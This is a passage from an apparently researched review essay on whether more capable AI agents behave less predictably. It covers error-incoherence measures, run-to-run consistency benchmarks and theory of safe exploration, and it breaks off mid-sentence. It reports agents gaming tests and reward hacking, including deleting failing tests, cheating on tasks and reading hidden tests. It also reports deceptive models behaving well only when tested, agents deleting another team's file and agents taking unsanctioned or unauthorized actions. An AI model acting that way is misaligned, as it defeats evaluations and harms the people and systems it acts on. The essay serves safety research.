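A developer can also make a model reason longer by raising its reasoning budget. When Hägele and colleagues did this on GPQA, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts at the same question.

This result counts against premise 2, the claim that exploring more makes an agent less predictable, because a larger budget gives a model more room to try and reject ideas. Hägele and colleagues suggest the models used the extra tokens to back up and correct mistakes, though they did not confirm this. As a rough sign of reconsideration, they measured how often open models wrote "Wait" relative to the length of their reasoning. On GPQA, this rate had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, models were less consistent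 on questions where they wrote "Wait" more often, which might mean they reconsidered too much.

Other studies disagree about whether reasoning makes errors more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping everything else the same. Across nearly 75,000 samples from five benchmarks, including samples from six other models, it found that with reasoning, wrong answers were more often the same wrong answer. This makes it riskier to ask a model several times and trust the most common answer.

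By contrast, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) inserted misleading passages into graduate economics questions and gave them to 38 models in five rounds. The passages made 37 of the models less accurate. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat their wrong answers, while those that reason by default became slightly less consistent. The effect of reasoning may therefore depend on why a model is wrong. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, reasoning could lead the model to it every time, but a misleading passage could make the model go back and forth and reach different answers on different attempts.

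Averaging several answers reduces variance more reliably. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and combined them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E for groups of E answers, as expected from statistical theory, while bias stayed the same. If bias² were 0.10 and variance were 0.30, averaging ten answers would reduce variance to 0.03, total error from 0.40 to 0.13, and error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.23.

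Averaging several answers works when a program can compare them before anyone uses them. It can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

### The dispute over what the ratio means

RobertM's main objection is that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A superintelligent system with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, although it hardly ever fails. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question would have an error-incoherence of 0. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken program. Error-incoherence measures how much of a system's error comes from variance rather than bias, but not how many errors it makes or how well it pursues a goal when it succeeds.

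A commenter raised the further problem that agents sometimes vary their behavior for good reasons. A skilled player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, and a good writing assistant doesn't write the same story twice. On a test with one correct answer, the measure would count such variety as error. The objection doesn't apply to the SWE-bench results, because two different repairs that pass every test both have zero error. The measure is therefore more useful for judging outcomes than individual choices.

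RobertM also argued that a lack of ability is different from a wrong goal. A small model that fails to find the bottom of the bowl has a large bias, but this doesn't show that it has a different goal. If bias falls as models grow, they may only have become more able. The artificial task therefore can't show whether a very capable system would pursue a goal that its developers did not intend.

RobertM also objected to the conclusions drawn for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues argued that AI systems are unlikely to become coherent optimizers without considerable effort, because such optimizers are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems. RobertM replied, borrowing an answer from Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are working hard to build ones that can complete long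 projects. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison but said it supported his point, because almost every desirable property takes hard work. He added that developers try to reduce the total number of errors and put little effort into changing the mix of bias and variance.

Both sides revised what they had written. After another commenter, David Johnston, challenged him, RobertM weakened his claim that coherence improved with size in almost every experiment. One of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers, suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency", and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written in a hurry. The revised post uses "error incoherence" and adds that the method needs tasks with well-defined targets,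 which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* also uses the narrower term, but still predicts more industrial accidents and less consistent pursuit of wrong goals.

### Accidents or pursuit of a wrong goal

Johnston gave the clearest argument for that prediction. Suppose a future model is very good at planning but has learned the wrong objective. It would be able to identify the action that best serves that objective, and would usually take it. Its failures should therefore be consistent, as when a game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead. A model's objective could also change at random each time, but such a model would probably keep abandoning its projects. If capable models' errors come mostly from variance, that is evidence against their having a well-developed wrong goal.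 Johnston considered the paper's evidence for this "extremely weak".

The results on length add something to his argument, because random and systematic errors build up at different rates. Suppose a model starts with a fixed bias² of 1, and each step adds an independent random error with a variance of 0.01. Error-incoherence would be 0.09 after 10 steps, 0.5 after 100 and 0.91 after 1,000. Now suppose the model starts with no bias, but each step pushes it 0.01 in the same wrong direction, in addition to the random error. Error-incoherence would be 0.91 after 10 steps. But bias² grows with the square of the number of steps, while variance grows only in proportion to it. After 1,000 steps, bias² would be 100 and variance 10, so error-incoherence would have fallen to 0.09.

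A model that steadily worked toward one wrong outcome should tend to make more consistent errors in longer runs. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent, which is some evidence that the models weren't working toward such an outcome on the tasks tested. It is much weaker evidence about other tasks or later models.

RobertM's reply concerns deceptive models, which would behave well during tests and pursue their own goals later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that deception would count as bias, since such a model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. He is right about the classification, but if a model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it, a benchmark would record only its ordinary mistakes, and these could vary a great deal.

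Inconsistent agents can also be dangerous. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that an amoeba may be far more coherent than a human, yet people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argues that the US Congress, which ranked among the least coherent organizations in the survey, would still pursue power and resources effectively if it could achieve almost anything it wanted. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If total capability rose from 10 to 100 while that fraction fell from 0.8 to 0.3, effective capability would rise from 8 to 30.

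Developers also choose which models to release. Another commenter argued that agents that can't coordinate their own actions will lose out to agents that can, both in training and in the market. Companies have a commercial reason to make agents coherent, even if intelligence alone doesn't.

Hägele and colleagues still consider wrong goals a risk. They distinguish a model's failure to learn its training objective from a mistake in the objective itself. For example, if developers reward a coding agent whenever no test fails, it might learn to delete failing tests, and a more capable agent would do this more reliably. Their experiments used tasks with clear objectives, so they expected little of this kind of bias, but they warn that it could dominate when developers specify objectives poorly. They therefore recommend more research on such reward hacking, a recommendation compatible with both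 sides' views on deceptive models.

### Exploration is one of several possible causes

Hägele and colleagues say they did not test what makes errors less consistent in longer runs. Exploration is a possible cause, because a model that tries more approaches has more chances to settle on a different one in each run, especially if it switches between thoughts before working them out. But at least three other explanations are plausible, and some have better evidence.

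One is accumulated noise. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because one tends to lead to another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews evidence of this from several kinds of agents. In one set of repeated runs, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous call was. A GPT-4 coding agent eventually made a successful edit 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit.

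*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes by software and computer-use agents. Invalid commands and repeated actions usually resulted from a fault several steps earlier. But in about 43 percent of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. Small differences early in a run could therefore lead to very different outcomes, even if the agent never chose to explore.

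An agent may also lose track of important information as its record of the task grows. A writer on LessWrong proposed that error-incoherence combines three failures. In the first, the agent has read the relevant instruction or warning but no longer takes it into account many steps later. In the second, it never looks for information it could easily have found. In the third, it considers everything relevant but still acts badly because its values are wrong for that situation. The writer predicted that losing track of information would explain most of the inconsistency in long runs, but had no data to test this.

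The evidence on lost context is mixed. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, every model in one long simulation of running a vending business had runs that went badly wrong, but not at the point when the context window filled up. That counts against a simple shortage of memory as the cause, though an agent can overlook an instruction that is still in its context. Failure to look for information is especially relevant to premise 2, because it means the agent explores too little. An agent that doesn't check whether a folder contains the only copy of some data may do no harm in one run and destroy the data in the next.

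Task difficulty is the remaining explanation. The median split holds the question fixed, but a question can become harder during an attempt. For example, a coding agent that starts with a poor design gives itself a harder problem than one that starts with a good design.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

To test these explanations, a researcher could save the files and the full record of an agent's run partway through a task. The agent would then continue from that point 30 times without any change and 30 times under each condition in the table.

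| Possible cause | Change to the continuations | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated noise | A checker corrects small slips after each step | Outcomes vary less |
| Lost context | The program repeats key instructions before important decisions | Outcomes vary less |
| Exploration | The agent tries one, three or nine alternatives before continuing | Outcomes vary more with more alternatives |
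| Task difficulty | The remaining task gets harder, but the number of steps stays the same | Variance changes without extra length |

The tasks should be ones the agent solves about 20 to 80 percent of the time, since there is little variation to explain if it nearly always succeeds or fails. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of a model's reasoning affected its accuracy mainly on questions it could sometimes solve, and made little difference on those that were very easy or very hard for it.

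Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a similar method on written reasoning. They altered one step in a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. When the alteration was a wrong number, the error spread to later reasoning 16 times as often on a hard set of arithmetic problems as on school math problems. Task difficulty accounted for nearly all of the variation their analysis could explain, and the type of alteration for less than 1 percent. The three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the result shows why a test of exploration needs to keep difficulty fixed.

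The exploration condition needs the most care. Trying nine alternatives uses more tokens than trying one, so the agent in the one-alternative condition should use the difference on something else, such as summarizing its work. The agent should try the alternatives in scratch copies so that their side effects don't make the task harder. In half of the runs, it could choose alternatives at random, and in the other half it could follow a fixed rule that favors the most uncertain option. If only the random runs became less consistent, the cause would be the randomness and not the exploration.

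The researcher would need to report bias and variance separately, because the ratio can rise when either falls. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples were enough for stable averages across a whole set of questions, but not always for a single question, so the experiment would need many tasks. It should also record the agent's steps separately from the final result, since exploration could make the steps less predictable without affecting how predictable the result is.

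## Whether stronger agents repeat themselves from run to run

Error-incoherence describes how a model's mistakes are distributed, but people who rely on an agent usually just want to know whether it will do tomorrow what it did today. If stronger agents explored more, and exploring made them less predictable, they should repeat themselves less. Researchers have tested this by running agents many times on the same tasks. Stronger agents mostly succeed more dependably, but there are many exceptions, and one popular measure can make an agent look more erratic as it improves.

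### Outcomes, steps and costs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They excluded another 24 airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

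Outcome consistency depends only on success and failure. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

Trajectory consistency compares the agent's steps across runs, scoring the mix of actions and their order separately. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file and calculates in one run, then opens the file, searches and calculates in the next. The mix is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits for three steps, so the order scores 0.33. Resource consistency measures how much costs, time and similar quantities vary across runs. If their standard deviation is half their mean, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

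Other researchers compare pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, with pass^k, the share solved in all k attempts. If an agent has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its pass^k for that task is p^k. An agent that always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks scores 70 percent on both pass@5 and pass^5. An agent with a 70 percent chance on every task also solves 70 on average, but its pass@5 is 99.8 percent and its pass^5 is 17 percent. Someone who needs every answer to be right would prefer the first agent.

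### Better models, but hardly more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found only modest outcome consistency in all the models, and even the newest were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks, although accuracy rose steadily over the same period. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, and on τ-bench they broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity.

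Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, which the researchers call a "what but not when" pattern. Their resource use also varied widely, especially on GAIA. On GAIA's harder questions, the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions, and most models' costs became less predictable. If those extra actions were exploration, these results support premise 2 for steps and costs, but not necessarily for outcomes.

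The results on size also seem to favor premise 2. Larger models were generally better calibrated, safer and less sensitive to changes in their instructions or tools, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary because these models have more ways to solve a problem. This interpretation explains varied steps better than varied outcomes. If an agent knows five methods and all of them work, it will succeed whichever one it picks, so its outcomes vary only if some of its methods fail.

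Researchers could test this idea by choosing tasks that a large and a small model solve equally often and counting the distinct methods each model uses across its runs. They could then give both models the same plan to follow. If the idea is right, the large model should use more methods when it is free to choose, and its extra variation should mostly disappear when it follows the given plan.

### How improvement can look erratic

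Simple arithmetic may explain part of the pattern. The table shows how each measure changes as an agent gets better at one hard task.

| Success rate | Outcome consistency | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 99.999% | 59% |

The agent improves at every step, but its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 before it recovers. An improving agent therefore looks more erratic until it succeeds half the time. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 has the same problem, growing from 41 to 94 percentage points and then shrinking back to 41. Only pass@5 and pass^5 themselves rise at every step.

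By the same arithmetic, an agent with an average success rate of a over many tasks cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². At 10 percent accuracy, the minimum is 0.64, so a weak model scores fairly well simply because it nearly always fails. At 50 percent accuracy, the score could be anything from 0 to 1. Using only five runs adds a smaller distortion. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time on each task will score 0.2 on average rather than 0, because chance makes its five results uneven.

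Real agents show the effect. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each GAIA question. They measured consistency by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. The last column below applies Rabanser and colleagues' formula to the variances Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues reported. Each cell gives GPT-4o's figure, then GPT-5's.

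| GAIA level | Accuracy | ICC | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 23% → 62% | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.69 → 0.78 |
| 2 | 23% → 54% | 0.66 → 0.75 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| 3 (hardest) | 7% → 44% | 0.30 → 0.63 | 0.83 → 0.62 |

On the hardest questions, GPT-5 succeeded almost seven times as often as GPT-4o. GPT-5's ICC was twice as high, but its outcome consistency was much lower, so which model was steadier depends on the measure. ICC is flawed because it depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent with a 99 percent chance of success on every task would have an ICC of zero.

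Arithmetic doesn't explain every such case so easily. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents, GPT-5 was right 77 percent of the time and GPT-4o with search 64 percent. GPT-5 was less consistent by both measures, with an ICC of 0.50 against GPT-4o's 0.74 and an outcome consistency of 0.64 against 0.75. One possible cause is that Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any run that reached 120 seconds and counted it as wrong, which could make a slower model fail at random.

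Rabanser and colleagues checked whether consistency in their GAIA results was lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, as one might expect. In most models, it rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder. This is still compatible with the arithmetic, because consistency would rise steadily in a model whose success rate fell from 40 to 5 percent and fall steadily in one whose rate fell from 90 to 50 percent.

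How much results vary from run to run therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On a fixed set, a stronger model should eventually have fewer tasks that it solves only sometimes. *ReSI-Math* (2026) found 69 such math problems for a Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters, 32 for one with 4 billion and 28 for one with 8 billion. But *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, predicts that results will keep varying because people will choose harder research tasks as models improve.

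### Whether the more accurate models were steadier

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, which require an agent to combine facts from several passages, and five times on each of 50 software repairs from SWE-bench. The table's last column gives the standard deviation of the number of steps as a percentage of the mean.

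| Model | Correct answers, HotpotQA | Different action sequences in ten runs, HotpotQA | Variation in number of steps, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 47% |

Claude was the steadiest model on both benchmarks, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. The two most accurate models were also the steadiest, but Llama was slightly more accurate than Gemini on HotpotQA and clearly less steady. The older GPT-4o averaged 2.5 action sequences on half of the questions, nearly the same as GPT-5, though it was right only 73 percent of the time. In this small group, stronger models therefore tended to be steadier, but not consistently.

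Disagreement between runs was a useful sign that an answer might be wrong. When an agent answered only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87 or 88 percent for every model except Gemini, though these models then answered only 54 to 62 percent of the questions. Comparing runs doesn't reveal a mistake that an agent makes every time, so a steadier agent's errors can be harder to detect. Of Claude's errors, 61 percent were on questions where it took nearly the same steps in every run, compared with 25 percent of Llama's.

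*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found little sign that larger models are more consistent. Six older models made ten attempts at each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. On a scale where 1 means using the same tools in the same order every time, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.92 and the larger GPT-4.1 scored 0.91, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.90 and GPT-4o scored 0.87. These differences are too small to show that the smaller versions were more consistent, but they fit Rabanser and colleagues' finding that larger models are little more consistent than smaller ones. Llama 3.3 70B was clearly the least consistent, at 0.71.

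These agents usually called their tools in the same order but varied the details, such as search terms and dates. The tasks typically needed only two or three calls, which left little room for the order to vary, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict "what but not when". The details varied most when the request was vague, and vagueness mattered more than the choice of model. Agents that changed their tools between runs failed more often, but changes in details made no clear difference. For example, a search for "alice" found the same person as a search for "Alice".

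Newer studies also show a loose link between capability and consistency. *AutoLab* (2026) gave 11 models three attempts at each of its long research and engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the steadiest results, and three of the four weakest models varied a great deal relative to their scores. But Kimi K2.6, a middling model, was among the least steady. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a clearer improvement across model generations. On every benchmark except HealthBench, newer models succeeded more often in repeated runs on the tasks within their reach. This need not conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' results, because a higher success rate counts as an improvement on this measure even when it lowers outcome consistency.

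Models of similar strength can also differ widely in how consistently they succeed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each of its engineering tasks, which involved unfamiliar software. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly stronger than GPT-6 Astra, earning full credit in 26.6 percent of its runs compared with 23.4 percent, but it was considerably less consistent. Claude earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but in all five runs on only nine. GPT earned it at least once on 36 tasks and in all five runs on 15.

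Measurements of consistency are uncertain. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of 50 tasks on which results varied between runs ranged from 18 percent for a GPT model to 46 percent for Claude Sonnet. But when the same Sonnet configuration was tested separately on the 87 tasks from which those 50 came, results varied on only 25 percent.

### Being right on every attempt

The newest evidence comes from questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 of these in groups of four close variants, keeping only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. They collected six answers to each question from 18 models. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to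 answer all four variants correctly four times each.

This drop is smaller than it would be if the mistakes were random. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8 percent of the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would get all 16 attempts right only 70 percent of the time, but it did so 92.4 percent of the time. It mostly failed on the same few questions. It solved 97.9 percent of questions at least once in four attempts and 97.5 percent every time, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 83.6 and 52.6 percent, a gap of 31 points.

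Part of this difference again follows from accuracy, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary. At Flash-Lite's accuracy, the largest possible gap is about 77 points, and its actual gap was 40 percent of that. At Astra's accuracy, the largest possible gap is about 8.5 points, and its actual gap was only 5 percent of that. For all but one of the other models, the share was between 16 and 30 percent, in no clear order. Astra was therefore unusually steady even for its accuracy, but among the other models, the steadier ones were steadier mainly because they were right more often.

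More reasoning can also make a model more consistent. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Astra averaged 14 reasoning tokens per question at a low reasoning setting and 204 at a very high one. At both settings it solved 97.9 percent of the questions at least once in four attempts, but the share it solved all four times rose from 90.7 percent at the low setting to 97.5 percent at the very high one. If the extra reasoning included internal search, this is direct evidence against premise 2. However, Gemini 4 Neon was about as consistent at either setting. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images, and misread images caused 73 percent of all wrong answers. The models had no tools, so the results may not apply to agents that act over many steps.

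### Temperature, servers and scaffolds

Some variation between runs depends on settings unrelated to a model's strength. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this, so those models ran at their default settings. This may have given them a source of randomness that older models lacked, which would make recent progress in consistency look smaller than it was.

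Mehta had the opposite problem with Gemini 3 Pro. At a temperature of 0.7, it first produced identical action sequences in more than 99 percent of runs because the service did not fully apply the temperature setting. After Mehta changed a second sampling setting, the results varied normally. Without that change, Gemini would have looked like the most consistent of the four models.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all variation either, because of the rounding differences on busy servers that Thinking Machines Lab traced. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench from three coding models, with ten attempts at each task in every configuration. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst rounds, and the variation was no smaller at temperature zero.

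In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens while trying to fix a fault in Django, a web framework. A trivial difference in wording then led the two runs to explore different amounts. In one, the model wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code, searched a single file and eventually put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote that it would "check" the source code, searched a whole folder, read the code more carefully and fixed the fault.

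Removing randomness can also make an agent worse. With the same software around it, a coding model called DeepSWE solved 31.4 percent of tasks at a temperature of 1 but 20.4 percent at 0.

Mehta concludes that consistency is a stable property of a model, because the rankings on HotpotQA and SWE-bench match. Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggest that it also depends on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. With one scaffold, Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of tasks on a single attempt, and five attempts added 12.7 percentage points. With another, it solved about 35 percent, and five attempts added up to 24.9 points. Changing only the scaffold may therefore change how much an agent's success depends on chance.

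## What exploration and inconsistency mean for safety

Premise 3 is that less predictable agents are less safe, or unsafe in a different way. How much one surprising action matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. An agent that deletes the only backup of a hospital's records has done permanent damage, even if it did so as a deliberate experiment and learned something.

### An agent that has to try everything

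Much of the theory of learning agents assumes ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state of its environment to any other. This assumption rules out permanent damage. It holds in bandit problems, where every lever stays available, and in chess training, where a program that loses a game starts another. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that nothing in such an environment is truly dangerous, since the agent can recover from every mistake. An algorithm that relies on being able to recover may fail catastrophically in the real world.

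They studied agents with a very general guarantee. The value of an agent's policy at a given moment is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its value approaches the best value available from its current position, with probability 1. An agent stuck in a pit therefore counts as optimal if its value approaches the best it can achieve from inside the pit.

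Even this forgiving guarantee is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption, an agent that meets it will with probability 1 be either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that the agent no longer has any recognizable opportunity to cause its own destruction. They compare this to a mental hospital, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient such an opportunity. An advanced agent that lost every such opportunity would lose much of its ability to do anything else.

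The No Heaven assumption is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Perfect rewards can still occur now and then, even infinitely often.

Like Lai and Robbins's proof about bandits, the argument compares the real world with an imaginary one. Suppose the agent keeps coming across a red button but never presses it again after the tenth time. Now imagine a world that is identical until the eleventh press, after which every reward is perfect forever. The agent never makes that press, so it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the imaginary world, one more press would give it a value of 1, but No Heaven keeps its value below 1 without that press. The agent is therefore not optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning applies to any number of presses and to any computable plan in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, so the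 agent must keep trying every such plan.

If one of those plans has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has at most a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 tries and at most a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000.

The theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's record of actions and observations, not only the agent's own destruction. According to the theorem, any such event either happens or becomes permanently unreachable. Deleting every customer's data could be such an event, so the result also matters to the people around the agent.

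An agent with this guarantee can also be dangerous without looking unpredictable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, cite a proof that no deterministic agent can have the guarantee. A randomized agent can, because it can explore less and less often without ever stopping. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore, on average, about 14 times in its first million steps and about seven more times in the next 999 million. By then an observer would hardly ever see it do anything unexpected, even though it will continue to explore occasionally.

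### Capable agents without the guarantee

A capable agent need not have this guarantee, so the theorem doesn't show that capable agents must destroy themselves. For example, a researcher who helped prove the theorem wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, doesn't have the guarantee either. Cohen and colleagues show how a simpler agent of the same kind, choosing between two buttons, stops exploring. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. At first the agent assigns a 50 percent chance to the second button always giving 0 and a 25 percent chance to it giving 1 from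 the start. Each step's reward counts 90 percent as much as the previous step's.

Trying the second button once at the start, and keeping to it if it pays, is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is better than the 0.5 from always pressing the safe button. But suppose the agent tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that it will ever pay is now only 1 in 103, so another try is worth at most 0.455, and the agent never presses it again. It may be wrong about the button, but it has good reason to stop.

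The guarantee also covers every computable environment, however strange. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that knows enough to rule out the imaginary world with the magic button, much as the right prior knowledge removed the minimum amount of exploration in bandit problems. And since the theorem is about an infinite future, it doesn't imply that disaster must happen by any particular date. The theorem is a reason not to promise that an agent will eventually do as well as possible in every environment, but it is not evidence that agents become riskier as they become more capable.

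### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an alternative called Mentee, which never explores on its own. To learn, it hands control to a mentor, such as a person, who chooses the action. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Mentee starts by assigning a probability to each possible environment and to each policy the mentor might be following. At each step it estimates how much these probabilities would change if the mentor took over for one step, two steps or longer. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of handing over control falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and may do better.

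Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random except to avoid them. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves, one of which used Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of its steps.

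This is a small test of an idealized agent, and the guarantee is incomplete. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and its exploitation can still end in disaster if it wrongly believes an untested action is good. It would not ask the mentor first, because it defers when it expects to learn from the mentor, whether or not the action is dangerous.

Other agents are designed to ask for help when they expect low rewards, or when the situation doesn't resemble anything familiar. All these designs take up people's time and depend on the agent noticing that it should ask. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Even an agent willing to ask when in doubt would have deleted the file without asking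 if it had been sure nobody needed it.

A person can instead review each action the agent proposes. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee if the person can recognize every dangerous action. But a person may be safer as a mentor than as a reviewer. For example, a skilled pilot may never fly a certain dangerous maneuver because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when a program proposes it.

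### Simulators, resets and limits on harm

Simulators avoid real damage because the agent never touches a real system. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used language models to simulate the computer systems in a cybersecurity test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra overstepped its permitted scope more often than two of its predecessors. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, which would have been reckless on a live network.

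A simulator can be inaccurate, so an agent may learn habits that work only in the simulator. A sealed copy of real software is more realistic, but an agent's actions can reach systems outside it. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents had taken unauthorized actions online during a UK safety evaluation.

Resettable environments let an agent work with real software and then undo what it did, as the coding agent in *SWE-Trail* did with copies of its workspace. Resetting can't undo emails, payments or anything else that leaves the workspace, so some designs allow only actions that the agent can probably reverse. Cohen and colleagues compare this approach to the way adults arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. An agent restricted in this way never learns about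 useful actions that it can't reverse, such as publishing a new version of a program. It also has to judge correctly which actions it can reverse.

Another approach limits expected harm, for example by having the agent judge each plan by its worst plausible result. If a familiar plan is worth 5 and a new one could be worth anything from −20 to 30, the agent chooses the familiar one and never finds out whether the new plan is worth 25. Designers also have to express harm as a number, which is easy for money but hard for a colleague's lost work.

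With language models, the limit is often just a sentence in the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without orders to solve them legitimately. The strictest wording, which listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but it increased cheating in four models.

Removing opportunities to cheat seems to work better than forbidding cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multistep tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the scoring code. Simple changes to the environment cut cheating from about 6.5 percent of attempts to 0.8 percent without lowering success on the tasks.

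But it is hard to be sure that every opportunity is gone. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task whose answer agents could find in the project's version history. After an attempted repair, the recorded method of retrieving the answer no longer worked, but a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Closing a shortcut can also make a task much harder. In a robot-modeling task, three models had succeeded by downloading a ready-made description. After the researchers blocked internet access, each model had three more attempts, and only one of those attempts succeeded.

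### Training an agent to be predictable

A developer can also reward predictability directly. In entropy-rate minimization, the agent maximizes

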